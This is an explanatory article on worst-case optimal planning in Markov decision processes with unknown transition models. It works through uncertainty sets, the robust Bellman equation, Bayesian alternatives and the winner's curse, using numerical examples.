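# Worst-case optimal planning under an unknown transition model

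## What it means to plan with an unknown transition model

Worst-case optimal planning, or robust planning, is a way to choose actions without knowing exactly how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The planner starts with a set of probability models, any of which might be true. It calculates each candidate plan's average reward under the model least favourable to that plan, then picks the plan for which this reward is highest. If the true model is in the set, the chosen plan earns at least this much on average. Researchers in operations research, control theory, formal verification and artificial intelligence have worked on the idea, mostly within the framework of Markov decision processes.

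### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a decision problem that unfolds in steps. For example, a shopkeeper decides each evening how much stock to order. The state s is the stock on the shelf, the action a is the size of the order, and the reward r(s,a) is the profit the shopkeeper can expect that day. Because demand is random, the current stock and the order do not fully determine tomorrow's stock. The transition model P gives the probability P(s′|s,a) that the next state will be s′, given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

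A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far, which makes it more flexible but harder to store. Policies can also choose actions at random. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) remarks that randomising is awkward in a field like healthcare, where someone would have to explain to practitioners why a treatment was chosen at random.

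The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

R(π,P) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here γ is the discount factor, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. 1 − γ can also be read as the probability, at each step, that the process ends and gives no further reward. The expectation E averages over the random transitions, so the return depends on both the policy and the transition model.

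Comparing all policies one by one would be hopeless, and luckily nobody has to. Write V(s) for the highest return attainable from state s. The best a planner can do in a state is to take the action for which the reward now, plus the average discounted value of the state that comes next, is highest. In symbols this is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Since V appears on both sides, the equation is solved by value iteration, which starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 44 passes cut it to a hundredth. Taking the maximising action in every state then gives a policy that is stationary, deterministic and optimal from every starting state.

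A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much the answer depends on P. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action swaps these probabilities. Both states lead straight back to the start, and only the good one gives a reward, which is 1. Solving the Bellman equation gives V(start) = γ max(p, 1 − p) / (1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.7, the first action is optimal and the value is about 3.32. If p is really 0.4, a planner who trusts the estimate of 0.7 takes the worse action on every visit to the start state and gets about 1.89, when the other action would have given 2.84.

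### Why the transition model is unknown

The Bellman equation takes P as given, but planners usually have to estimate it from limited data. If an action has succeeded in seven of ten trials, the natural estimate of its success probability is 0.7. Yet an action with a true probability of 0.5 would succeed at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time, so the data hardly rule out 0.5. An MDP with many states needs such an estimate for every state-action pair, including pairs with very little data.

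More computing does not always help. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes verification problems with so many states that engineers cannot build the full model and have to sample from it, which brings back statistical error. With enough runs, planners can estimate a simulator's probabilities as closely as they like, but the simulator may still differ from the world. Probabilities also change over time, so the shopkeeper would learn little about July customers from a longer record of winter ones.

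Small errors in P can cause large losses. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that optimal solutions may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give the same warning about even small perturbations. One reason is that the return involves products of transition probabilities along a path, so errors at successive steps can compound. According to Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the practice of the time was to ignore the errors and plan as if the estimate were correct. These warnings don't establish how often large losses occur. In many problems the best action is the same under every plausible model, and then the error causes no loss.

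### Chance and ignorance

An outcome can be unpredictable for two reasons. The first is chance. Suppose the planner knows that an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. No one can predict the result of the next try, but the average over many tries will settle near 7. An ordinary MDP handles chance fully because it uses the expected return, which averages over the possible outcomes.

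Now suppose the planner knows only that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9. Playing many times no longer solves the problem, because if the true probability is 0.5, ten thousand plays will average about 5, even if the planner expected 7. The planner is ignorant of which model is true. More data can reduce this ignorance, but no amount of data makes a fair coin predictable. Iyengar follows decision analysts in using "uncertainty" for chance with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities. Most later writers on MDPs don't follow this usage and call the set of candidate models an "uncertainty set", although it represents ignorance. Other papers use "ambiguity set" to mean the same thing.

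People disagree about whether the distinction between ignorance and chance should affect decisions. A planner who can assign believable probabilities to the candidate models can average over them, which treats ignorance much like chance. The case for treating ignorance separately is strongest when the planner would have to make up those probabilities, or can act only once and cannot accept a plan that is good only on average.

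### The worst-case objective

The robust planner begins with an uncertainty set U, a collection of transition models that it treats as possible. The simplest recipe takes the nominal model, meaning the single best estimate, and lets each of its probabilities vary by up to some margin ε, so long as the probabilities out of each state and action still sum to one. The objective is then

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π,P) ]

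The inner minimum is the worst-case return of the policy π. A robust policy is one that maximizes this worst-case return.

Researchers often describe the formula as a game. The planner announces a policy, and an opponent called nature then picks the model in U under which that policy performs worst. The order matters because nature sees the policy before choosing, while the planner must commit first. This description doesn't imply that the world is hostile. In the formula above, nature picks one model at the outset and can't change it, although a history-dependent policy can react to what happens along the way. Other versions let nature choose again at each step, and under certain conditions on U these lead to a robust counterpart of the Bellman equation.

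If the true model is in U, the robust policy's return under that model is at least its minimum return over U, which is the value the planner computed. When the planner builds U from random data, this guarantee holds with at least the probability that U contains the true model, called the coverage of U.

The simplest example has one decision and no later steps. A safe action returns 6. A risky action returns 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is 10p. The best estimate of p is 0.7, and the uncertainty set is the interval [0.5, 0.9].

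| Action | Return if p = 0.5 | Return if p = 0.7 | Return if p = 0.9 | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Risky | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

A planner who relies on the best estimate compares 7 with 6 and takes the risky action. The worst-case planner compares 5 with 6 and takes the safe action, which guarantees 6. Both calculations are correct. On average, the risky action returns 1 less than the safe one if p is 0.5, and 3 more if p is 0.9.

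The two actions break even at p = 0.6, so the worst-case planner refuses the risk whenever the lower end of the interval is below 0.6. The upper end has no effect. Stretching the interval to [0.5, 1] would make the risky action look better to most people but would not change the worst-case planner's choice. Narrowing it to [0.65, 0.75] would lead both planners to take the risk. Much of the later debate about robust planning is about who sets the interval and how.

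The worst-case return is guaranteed only as an average over chance, so a single play can return less. The safe action returns 6 every time, but a planner with only the risky action would have a worst-case return of 5 and could still receive nothing on a given play.

### Origins

Before the rule was used in MDPs, the statistician Abraham Wald developed it in work published between 1939 and 1950 as a way to rank decisions by their worst outcomes when no probabilities are available. It is known as Wald's maximin rule. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, a technical report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied MDPs with uncertain probabilities. According to Goyal and Grand-Clement, the first robust treatment came a decade later. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*,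 adapted a standard MDP algorithm to find the policy with the best worst case. They did the same for the most favourable case and used the two results as lower and upper bounds in a Bayesian version of the problem, which averages over models, so this early paper already included both rival approaches. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, let the planner describe each set of possible probabilities by linear inequalities, which could express either statistical confidence limits or a verbal statement of likelihood. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, studied a simpler class that computers can solve efficiently, in which each probability and reward has only a lower and an upper bound.

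Two papers of 2005 gave the subject its modern form. In his earlier report, Iyengar had criticised Satia and Lave, White and Eldeib, and others after them for not explaining how to construct the set, and for using methods that needed at least ten times as much computation as ordinary planning. The first criticism seems slightly unfair to White and Eldeib, who did have confidence limits in mind. Iyengar (2005) proved that the main results for ordinary MDPs carry over when the set has a property called rectangularity, which means roughly that the choice of transition probabilities in one place does not restrict the choice in another. He took the idea from economists who study decisions with several candidate probability distributions. Nilim and El Ghaoui, working independently, showed that with sets based on statistical likelihood or entropy, the robust calculation takes only slightly more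 computation than the ordinary one. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time, even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. Some improvement was expected because the robust strategy optimises the worst case, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the fact that there was one.

### Where planners disagree

There are broadly four approaches to planning with an unknown transition model. The first is to plan on the best estimate, or on an average over models, and accept that the plan will sometimes rest on wrong probabilities. The second is to plan against the worst model in a set, which guarantees a minimum level of performance for every model in that set. The third is to keep some protection against bad models but limit the caution, for instance by measuring how far a plan falls short of the best one available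 or by ignoring the least likely models. The fourth is to leave the matter open, with the agent planning cautiously while it keeps learning which model is true.

Part of the disagreement is about facts, namely how sensitive plans are to errors in P and how much return a robust policy gives up when the estimate was good. Part of it is about how to model ignorance, and especially whether anyone has trustworthy probabilities over the candidate models. The hardest questions are how to choose the set of candidate models and, for an engineer who wants to use the worst-case return as evidence that a system is safe, how to persuade other people that the set contains the true model.

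## Planning on the best estimate or on an average of models

Most planners use the nominal model or an average over many models, without building an uncertainty set. One argument for this is that a worst-case planner gives up return whenever the true model is more favorable than the worst model in its set.

### Treating the estimate as true

Planning on the nominal model uses standard methods. The planner counts transitions, turns the counts into probabilities and runs value iteration. If data keep arriving for every state-action pair, the nominal model approaches the true one and the loss from using it goes to zero.

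The simulation lemma bounds how much an agent can lose by planning on an inaccurate model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no return can exceed 1/(1−γ). Let P be the true model and P̂ the nominal one, and suppose their L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, is at most ε for every state and action. With two possible outcomes, an estimate of 0.70 for a true probability of 0.65 has an L1 error of 0.1, because both probabilities are off by 0.05.

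Now fix a policy, and write V(s) and V̂(s) for its return from state s under P and P̂. Both obey the Bellman equation without the maximum, since the policy has already chosen the action a. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s,a) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] V̂(s′)

The first sum is error inherited from later states. If D is the largest gap in any state, this part is at most γD. The second sum is the new error from the current step. An L1 error of ε means that at most ε/2 of the probability sits on the wrong next states (the L1 error counts it twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus), and each misplaced unit can change the value by at most 1/(1−γ). So D ≤ γD + γε/(2(1−γ)), and solving for D gives the lemma:

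|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γε / (2(1−γ)²)

This bounds the error in evaluating one policy, and it also limits the loss from choosing the wrong one. The planner can undervalue the truly best policy by at most the bound and overvalue the chosen policy by at most the same amount. Since the chosen policy's estimated value was at least as high, its true value falls short of the best by at most twice the bound.

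With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the lemma bounds the error at 4.5 when the highest possible return is 10, which is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the bound is uninformative because it rises to 495, while the highest possible return is only 100.

Part of the problem is the proof, which lets a fresh 5% of the probability go astray at every step, even after all of it has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two models' predictions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ, and adding up the discounted differences gives a bound of

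1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For ε = 0.1, this bound on the gap is 3.1 out of a maximum value of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 83 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. The bound is tight, because Lobel and Parr also give an example that reaches it. In their example, the process stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step under one model, but under the other it moves with probability 0.05 per step to a state with no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how planners learn their models, since better analysis of the gap won't help much.

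The same kind of leak can make the planner choose a much worse policy. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks permanently, and it can be run by method A or method B. The planner estimates breakdown probabilities of 4.9% per step for A and 5% for B, so it picks A. If the true probabilities are 9.9% and 0%, both estimated transition distributions are within 0.1 of the true ones in L1 distance. But at γ = 0.99 the planner expects a return of about 17 and gets about 9, while B would have given 100.

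A better defence of standard planners than the lemma is that real errors rarely all push in the worst direction. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) used records of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order firm that must decide who gets each catalogue. They assigned each customer to one of 64 states, based on how recently, how often and how expensively that customer had bought. They split the data into 250 parts, estimated a model from each, and used each model to calculate the value of the firm's existing mailing policy. The full data, which they treated as the truth, gave $28.54 per customer. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, with a standard deviation of $0.97.

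That's a respectable result for planning on estimates, and the errors grew only modestly with the horizon. In a second split, into 100 larger parts, the standard deviation was 3.4% of the policy's value at γ = 0.9 and 5.3% at γ = 0.996. Over the same range, the simulation lemma's bound grows about 28-fold as a share of the highest possible return. But these estimates rested on thousands of observations per state, which few planners have, and they concerned a policy the firm was already using rather than one chosen because it looked good in the estimated model.

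### Averaging over models

A Bayesian planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over transition models, and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, use a common choice of prior, the Dirichlet distribution, which works like a stock of imaginary observations. If the prior for one state and action contains αⱼ imaginary transitions to state j, and the planner then sees Nⱼ real ones, the average belief about that transition's probability is

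(αⱼ + Nⱼ) / (α₀ + N)

where α₀ and N are the totals. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, seven successes in ten trials give 8/12, or about 0.67, where the plain estimate was 0.70.

In the safe-or-risky choice, suppose every value of p in [0.5, 0.9] is equally likely. For a single decision, the Bayesian planner needs only the average of p, which is 0.7. The risky action then has an average return of 7, against 6 for the safe one, so the planner takes the risk, as the best-estimate planner did.

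Over many steps, averaging the models and then calculating the return gives a different answer from calculating the return under each model and then averaging. If a planner thinks a machine is equally likely to have a 3% or a 7% chance of breaking at each step, the average model has a 5% chance, and the machine is worth 16.8 under it at γ = 0.99. Under the two separate models, the machine is worth 25.2 and 12.6, which average 18.9.

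The planner can also learn along the way, and a full Bayesian plan takes this into account from the start. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the belief b becomes part of the state. The Bellman equation turns into

V(s,b) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P_b(s′|s,a) V(s′,b′) ]

Here P_b is the transition model averaged over the current belief b, and b′ is the belief after the planner takes action a in state s and observes a transition to s′. The planner can now solve a much larger MDP, whose transition model is known, in place of the original one.

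The equation also accounts for the value of information, because an action affects both where the process goes next and what the planner will believe. Suppose the safe-or-risky choice repeats with γ = 0.9. After one success with the risky action, its expected return rises from 7 to 7.19, and after one failure it drops to 6.56. Three failures in a row bring it just below 6, and the safe action then has the higher expected immediate return. The Bayesian planner therefore starts with the risky action but can switch to the safe one later. A worst-case planner that commits to one action at the start chooses the safe action and receives 6 every time.

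To see information change a decision, raise the safe return to 7.1. Now the safe action wins any single comparison, 7.1 against 7, and a planner who ignores learning would take it forever, for a discounted total of 71. A better plan tries the risky action once, stays with it after a success and switches to the safe action after a failure. Its expected total is about 71.5. The first step costs 0.1 on average, and what the planner learns from it is worth more. (A planner who only ever takes the safe action learns nothing about the risky one.)

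If problems occur with the frequencies the prior assigns them, no method achieves a higher average return than the optimal plan for the Bayes-adaptive MDP. This is the best argument for averaging over models. Advocates of worst-case planning accept it but doubt that anyone has a prior that accurate.

Exact solutions are also impractical except in small problems, because the number of possible beliefs grows with every observation and every extra state-action pair. Posterior sampling is a popular shortcut that draws one model at random from the current belief, plans as if it were true for a while, then updates the belief and draws again. Russel (2019), in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, calls it simple and computationally efficient. The method explores because the draws vary, but it never calculates the value of information.

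### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Planning on estimates introduces two biases. One affects even a policy fixed in advance. It arises because the return is not a linear function of the transition probabilities, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. In the machine example, if the true breakdown probability is 5% and the estimate is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the calculated value is 2.1 too high on average, even though the estimate is right on average. For a fixed policy this bias is usually minor. Mannor and colleagues derive an approximate formula for it and show that it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of observations N grows, while the standard deviation shrinks only like 1/√N, so random error is the larger problem when there is plenty of data.

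The other bias arises because the planner chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Mannor and colleagues illustrate it with one state and two actions, both of which give random rewards with a true average of zero. The planner estimates each action's average reward from n trials and takes the action with the higher estimate. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the higher of the two is positive on average. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and n = 100, the higher estimate is too high by an average of about 0.056 per step, or 0.56 in total discounted reward at γ = 0.9.

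The same argument applies to policies. The planner chooses the policy with the highest estimated return, so this estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best policy. The truly best policy's estimate is about right on average, apart from the small bias just described, and its true return is at least as high as the chosen policy's. On average, therefore, the chosen policy's estimated return is higher than its true return. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

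An inflated forecast does harm only if it changes which policy the planner picks. This happens when some options have much less data behind them than others, because the estimates for those options have the largest errors and are the most likely to be far too high. Suppose a planner can take a safe action that returns 6 or any of twenty risky actions, each of which returns 10 with a true probability of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It has tried each risky action ten times. The chance that at least one of them succeeded seven times or more is about 98%. The planner will therefore nearly always choose a risky action with an estimated return of 7 or more, and get 5 on average.

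Mannor and colleagues propose choosing the policy on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other. They find that this removes the bias from choosing if the errors in the two halves are independent, which they would not be if both models shared a wrong assumption. The method corrects the forecast of the policy's return but does not improve the choice of policy. They say they have no solution for the choice, because the missing information isn't in the data. The second half also doesn't show the best attainable return, since the policy being tested may not be the best one. van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, shows that no estimator of the highest of several unknown averages is unbiased for every possible distribution.

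Researchers have been slow to adopt even the partial repair. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade. All but two used a model estimated from data to evaluate their policies, a method that the three researchers regard as flawed because of the winner's curse.

If a Bayesian planner's prior is accurate, its posterior average already accounts for lucky streaks, and picking the action with the highest average adds no bias. In the example with twenty risky actions, a planner with long experience of similar actions might start with 50 imaginary successes and 50 imaginary failures for each. Seven successes in ten would then raise the estimate only to 0.52, and the planner would take the safe action. If it started with one imaginary success and one failure instead, the estimate would be 0.67, and the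 planner would again make the mistake of choosing a risky action.

### How much a hostile model can cost

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, set out to prove that planners need robust policies. Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two deterministic models. The planner starts in state 0, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or move to state 1 for a reward of −100γ/99. In state 1 it can collect a reward of 1. Under the nominal model it then stays in state 1 and can collect that reward again at every step. Under the hostile model it returns to state 0 after each reward of 1 and has to take the negative reward again to get back to state 1.

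The best policy for the nominal model leaves state 0, which incurs a penalty, and then collects reward. Under the worst-case model, the same policy loses a little on every round trip because the penalty is slightly larger than the discounted reward. Its return is −γ/(99(1−γ²)). The robust policy stays in state 0 and gets 0 under both models. The two worst-case returns therefore differ by at least c/(1−γ), with c = γ/198. Since returns cannot exceed about 1/(1−γ), Panaganti and Kalathil conclude that the worst-case return of a non-robust policy can be as bad as that of an arbitrary policy, up to a constant factor.

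At γ = 0.9, the best-estimate policy earns 8.09 under the nominal model and −0.05 under the hostile one. The robust policy gives up 8.09 to avoid losing 0.05. A planner averaging over the two models would choose the robust policy only if it gave the hostile model a probability above 99.4%. Under the hostile model, a planner that learns would lose about 0.009, because it would learn from one round trip back to state 0 to stop there.

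A gap theorem of this kind proves only that some hostile model exists, and that model may be very improbable. I think this objection defeats the example but not the general point, because more worrying examples are easy to build. Suppose a machine yields 1 per step and, on the best estimate, never breaks, while the alternative yields a certain 0.9 per step. At γ = 0.99 the machine is worth 100 and the alternative 90. If the machine in fact has a 5% chance per step of breaking for good, it is worth only 16.8. Choosing the machine then has a worst-case loss of 73 relative to the alternative, and a planner that averages over the two models should switch to the alternative once it gives the hostile model a probability above 12%. Learning helps little, because the first clear evidence is the breakdown.

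Panaganti and Kalathil's experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. In one, a gambler bets on coin flips until he has $100 or nothing. They planned for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, then lowered that probability for the test. The ordinary policy's winning rate fell sharply, and the robust policy did consistently better. But they tested the kind of error that the robust policy was built to withstand, and they don't say how often a gambler's estimate would be that far off.

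### Where the prior comes from

Averaging over models answers the worst-case planner's concern only if the probabilities assigned to the models are justified. Often several priors seem equally reasonable and lead to different decisions. For example, a planner who wants to assume nothing about p beyond its range of [0.5, 0.9] could put a uniform prior on p, or on 1/p, the average number of tries the risky action takes to succeed. The average of p is 0.70 under the first prior and 0.66 under the second. If the safe action returned 6.8, the planner would take the risk under the first prior but not under the second.

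Data eventually overwhelm differences like this, but that can take a very long time when the event is rare. Suppose the machine has run for 100 steps without breaking. A planner who began with one imaginary breakdown and one imaginary survival now puts the breakdown probability at about 1%. One who began with 0.01 of a breakdown and 0.99 of a survival puts it at about 0.01%. At γ = 0.99, the machine is worth 51 under the first probability and 99 under the second. Both planners saw the same 100 safe steps, so almost all of the difference comes from the prior.

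The best-estimate planner has no prior, but it has the same problem because it assigns zero probability to a breakdown it has never seen. Mannor and colleagues explicitly assume in their analysis that any transition missing from the data is impossible. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, which happens with a probability of 1% per step. It has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps, and if it does, a planner with a discount factor of 0.99 will value it at 100 when it is worth about 50.

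A Bayesian planner can make a version of this mistake that is even harder to correct. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the data under that model, so a model that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the data. Suppose the planner's prior for p covers only [0.65, 0.9] and the true value is 0.4. As failures accumulate, its belief moves towards 0.65 but cannot go lower. It still values the risky action at about 6.5, so it keeps taking it and earns an average of 4 per play when it could earn 6. As it keeps playing, it becomes more certain that p is 0.65. A planner that estimated p by counting successes would have found that it was lower, but a worst-case planner with [0.65, 0.9] as its uncertainty set would also have taken the risky action.

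## Planning against the worst model in a set

A worst-case planner needs a set U of candidate models that contains the true one, but it doesn't need probabilities for them. Its guarantee is weaker than that of a Bayesian planner with an accurate prior, because it ensures a minimum expected return but not the highest average return.

### The guarantee

The robust policy π* has worst-case return z, the minimum of R(π*,P) over all models P in U. If the true model P₀ is in U, then R(π*,P₀) ≥ z, because the minimum over a set is never higher than the value at any member. The same argument shows that any policy's return under P₀ is at least its own worst-case return, and the robust policy is the one whose worst-case return is highest.

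When the planner builds U from random data, the return reaches z with probability at least equal to the coverage of U. The probability can be higher because the return still reaches z if U misses P₀ in a favourable direction. For example, if the risky action's success probability is 0.95 and the set is [0.5, 0.9], the action still returns more than its floor of 5.

The guarantee also holds despite the winner's curse. If P₀ is in U, every policy's floor is valid at the same time, so the planner can compare any number of policies on the same data without making any floor too high. In the earlier example, twenty risky actions each have a true success probability of 0.5. If all twenty intervals contain 0.5, none has a lower end above 0.5. No risky action then has a worst-case return above 5, so the planner takes the safe action and gets 6. However, the more intervals there are, the wider each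 one must be for all of them to contain the true probabilities.

The floor is an average over chance, so a single run can end far below it. The machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks is an example. If the planner knows only that the chance of a breakdown is at most 5% per step, the worst-case return at γ = 0.99 is 16.8. When the true chance is 5%, a run has to last 19 steps to collect that much. About 60% of runs end sooner, and one in twenty collects only a single reward. The average is 16.8 because a few machines last a very long time.

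### The robust Bellman equation

Comparing policies one by one is as impractical here as in an ordinary MDP, and each comparison also requires a minimisation over U. The problem is NP-hard for general U. It becomes manageable if U is sa-rectangular, meaning that each state-action pair (s,a) has its own set P(s,a) of next-state distributions and U contains every combination of choices from these sets.

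Suppose the planner already knew the value V(s′) of every next state. If it took action a in state s, nature would choose the distribution in P(s,a) with the lowest average value. Rectangularity means that this choice costs nature nothing anywhere else. The planner would then pick the action that does best against nature's response, so

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ min over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

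This is the robust Bellman equation. It differs from the ordinary one only in the inner minimum.

The single-step equation also solves the original problem, in which nature picks one model at the outset and keeps it. To see why, let V* solve the equation, and let π* take the maximising action in each state. Let P* consist of nature's minimising distributions for all states and actions, including the actions that π* never takes. By rectangularity, P* is in U.

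The policy π* earns at least V* under any model in U, because the equation already takes the minimum over P(s,a) at each step. No policy earns more than V* under P*, because replacing the inner minimum with P* gives the ordinary Bellman equation for P*, which V* solves. So the worst-case return of π* is V*, and no other policy, even one that depends on the whole history, has a higher one. π* is also optimal for the single model P*, a fact that critics of the worst-case rule have used effectively.

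The equation has exactly one solution. Let T be the operation of putting a value function into the right-hand side, and let V and W be two value functions that differ by at most D in any state. Their averages under any one distribution also differ by at most D. Let p be the distribution in the set that minimizes the average of W. The average of V under p is at most D above that minimum, so the minimum for V is too. The same holds with V and W exchanged, so the two minima differ by at most D. Taking the best action can't widen this gap, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so TV and TW differ by at most γD. Repeated applications of T therefore converge to the same V* from any starting guess.

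### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration applies T over and over:

1. Start with any value for each state, for instance 0.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in P(s,a) with the lowest average value, multiply that average by γ and add r(s,a).
3. Give each state the highest of these numbers among its actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1−γ). Then take the maximising action in every state.

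Once the values are within ε of V*, the worst-case return of the chosen policy is within 2γε/(1−γ) of the best. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the policy falls short by at most 0.18, and the maximum possible return is 10. If the values start at 0, they come within 0.01 of V* after at most 66 passes. At γ = 0.99, the same precision can take 917 passes.

Robust policy iteration works on policies instead of values:

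1. Start with any policy.
2. Find nature's worst response to it, and calculate the policy's value in each state under that response.
3. In each state, use these values to find the action with the best worst case, and switch to it.
4. If any action changed, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In an ordinary MDP, step 2 means solving a system of linear equations. Here it also means finding the worst distributions for the planner's fixed policy. This problem is itself an MDP, in which the actions in each state are the distributions nature may choose and the reward is the planner's loss. Policy iteration can solve this inner MDP. It guesses a distribution for each state, solves the linear equations for the values, replaces each distribution with the worst one given those values, and repeats the last two steps until the distributions stop changing.

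Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann compare the two methods in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Both are guaranteed to shrink the error by a factor of γ per round, but policy iteration tends to do better in practice when γ is close to 1. However, step 2 takes so much computation that policy iteration has been confined to small problems. Satia and Lave, and later White and Eldeib, tried to reduce this work by evaluating each policy only roughly before improving it, but later research has cast doubt on whether their methods always converge. When the planner maximises against a only partly computed response from nature, the policy and the response can cycle forever, and several natural versions of robust policy iteration do loop on some inputs. Ho and colleagues credit Kaufman and Schaefer (2013) with the first version that provably converges, and they extend the idea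 to a wider class of sets.

### A backup by hand

Updating one state's value is called a backup, and nearly all the extra computation in robust planning comes from the backup's inner minimum over the uncertainty set. Suppose an action leads to three possible next states, worth 10, 4 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average next-state value under the estimate is 6 + 1.2 + 0 = 7.2. Now let the uncertainty set contain every distribution whose L1 distance from the estimate is at most 0.4. L1 distance counts probability moved between states twice, so at most 0.2 can be moved.

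Nature lowers the value most by moving probability from the best state to the worst. Each unit moved from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0 lowers the average by 10, while a unit moved from the middle state would lower it by only 4. The worst distribution is therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the value falls to 4 + 1.2 + 0 = 5.2. If another action has the same immediate reward and leads for certain to a state worth 6, the worst-case planner takes it, while the best-estimate planner takes the uncertain action.

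While the best state still has probability to lose, each extra 0.1 of budget lowers the value by 0.5, so the planner is indifferent between the two actions at a budget of 0.24. At 1.2 the best state has no probability left, and nature starts taking it from the middle state. At 1.8 all the probability is on the worst state and the value is 0. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) built an algorithm on this pattern in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*. It starts with a budget of zero and follows nature's response as the budget grows, switching to a new pair of states whenever a state runs out of probability. They designed it for a harder case, in which shifting one state's probability may use more of the budget than shifting another's, so the worst state isn't always the one that receives the probability.

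### Intervals and Kullback-Leibler sets

In an interval MDP, each probability has its own lower and upper bound. The planner solves the inner problem by giving every next state its lower bound, then assigning the remaining probability to the worst state up to its upper bound, then to the next worst, until none is left. If each estimate in the example may be off by 0.1, the lower bounds are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which leaves 0.3 to assign. The worst state gets 0.2 and the middle one gets 0.1. The value is then 6.2, so the uncertain action still beats the certain 6.

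Other sets measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a candidate q and an estimate p̂ is Σ q(s′) log[ q(s′) / p̂(s′) ]. The set contains every q with a divergence of at most δ. Searching it directly would mean searching over as many numbers as there are next states, but the problem has a dual, an equivalent problem with only one unknown. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use it in this form:

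min over q of Σ q(s′) V(s′) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ log Σ p̂(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) − λδ ]

The best λ is the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the divergence budget δ grows. Nature multiplies each estimated probability by exp(−V(s′)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one, which shifts probability smoothly from high-value states to low-value ones. A small budget makes λ large, so the probabilities change only slightly. With δ = 0.168, just large enough for the set to contain the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the best λ is about 6.7 and the worst-case value falls to 5.0.

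| Set around the estimate | Nature's probabilities for the states worth 10, 4 and 0 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 7.2 |
| Each probability within 0.1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 6.2 |
| L1 distance up to 0.4 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 5.2 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence up to 0.168 | 0.34, 0.41, 0.25 | 5.0 |

The shape of the set matters most for events that the planner has never seen. If p̂ gives a breakdown zero probability, any q that gives it positive probability has infinite divergence, so no Kullback-Leibler set of this form contains a model with a breakdown, however large δ is. The planner therefore ignores the risk of a breakdown, just as a planner using only the best estimate would. An L1 set allows breakdowns if the planner has listed them among the possible next states. But the worst-case model can then shift as much probability as the set allows to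 the worst listed state, even if the planner has good reason to think that state is unreachable.

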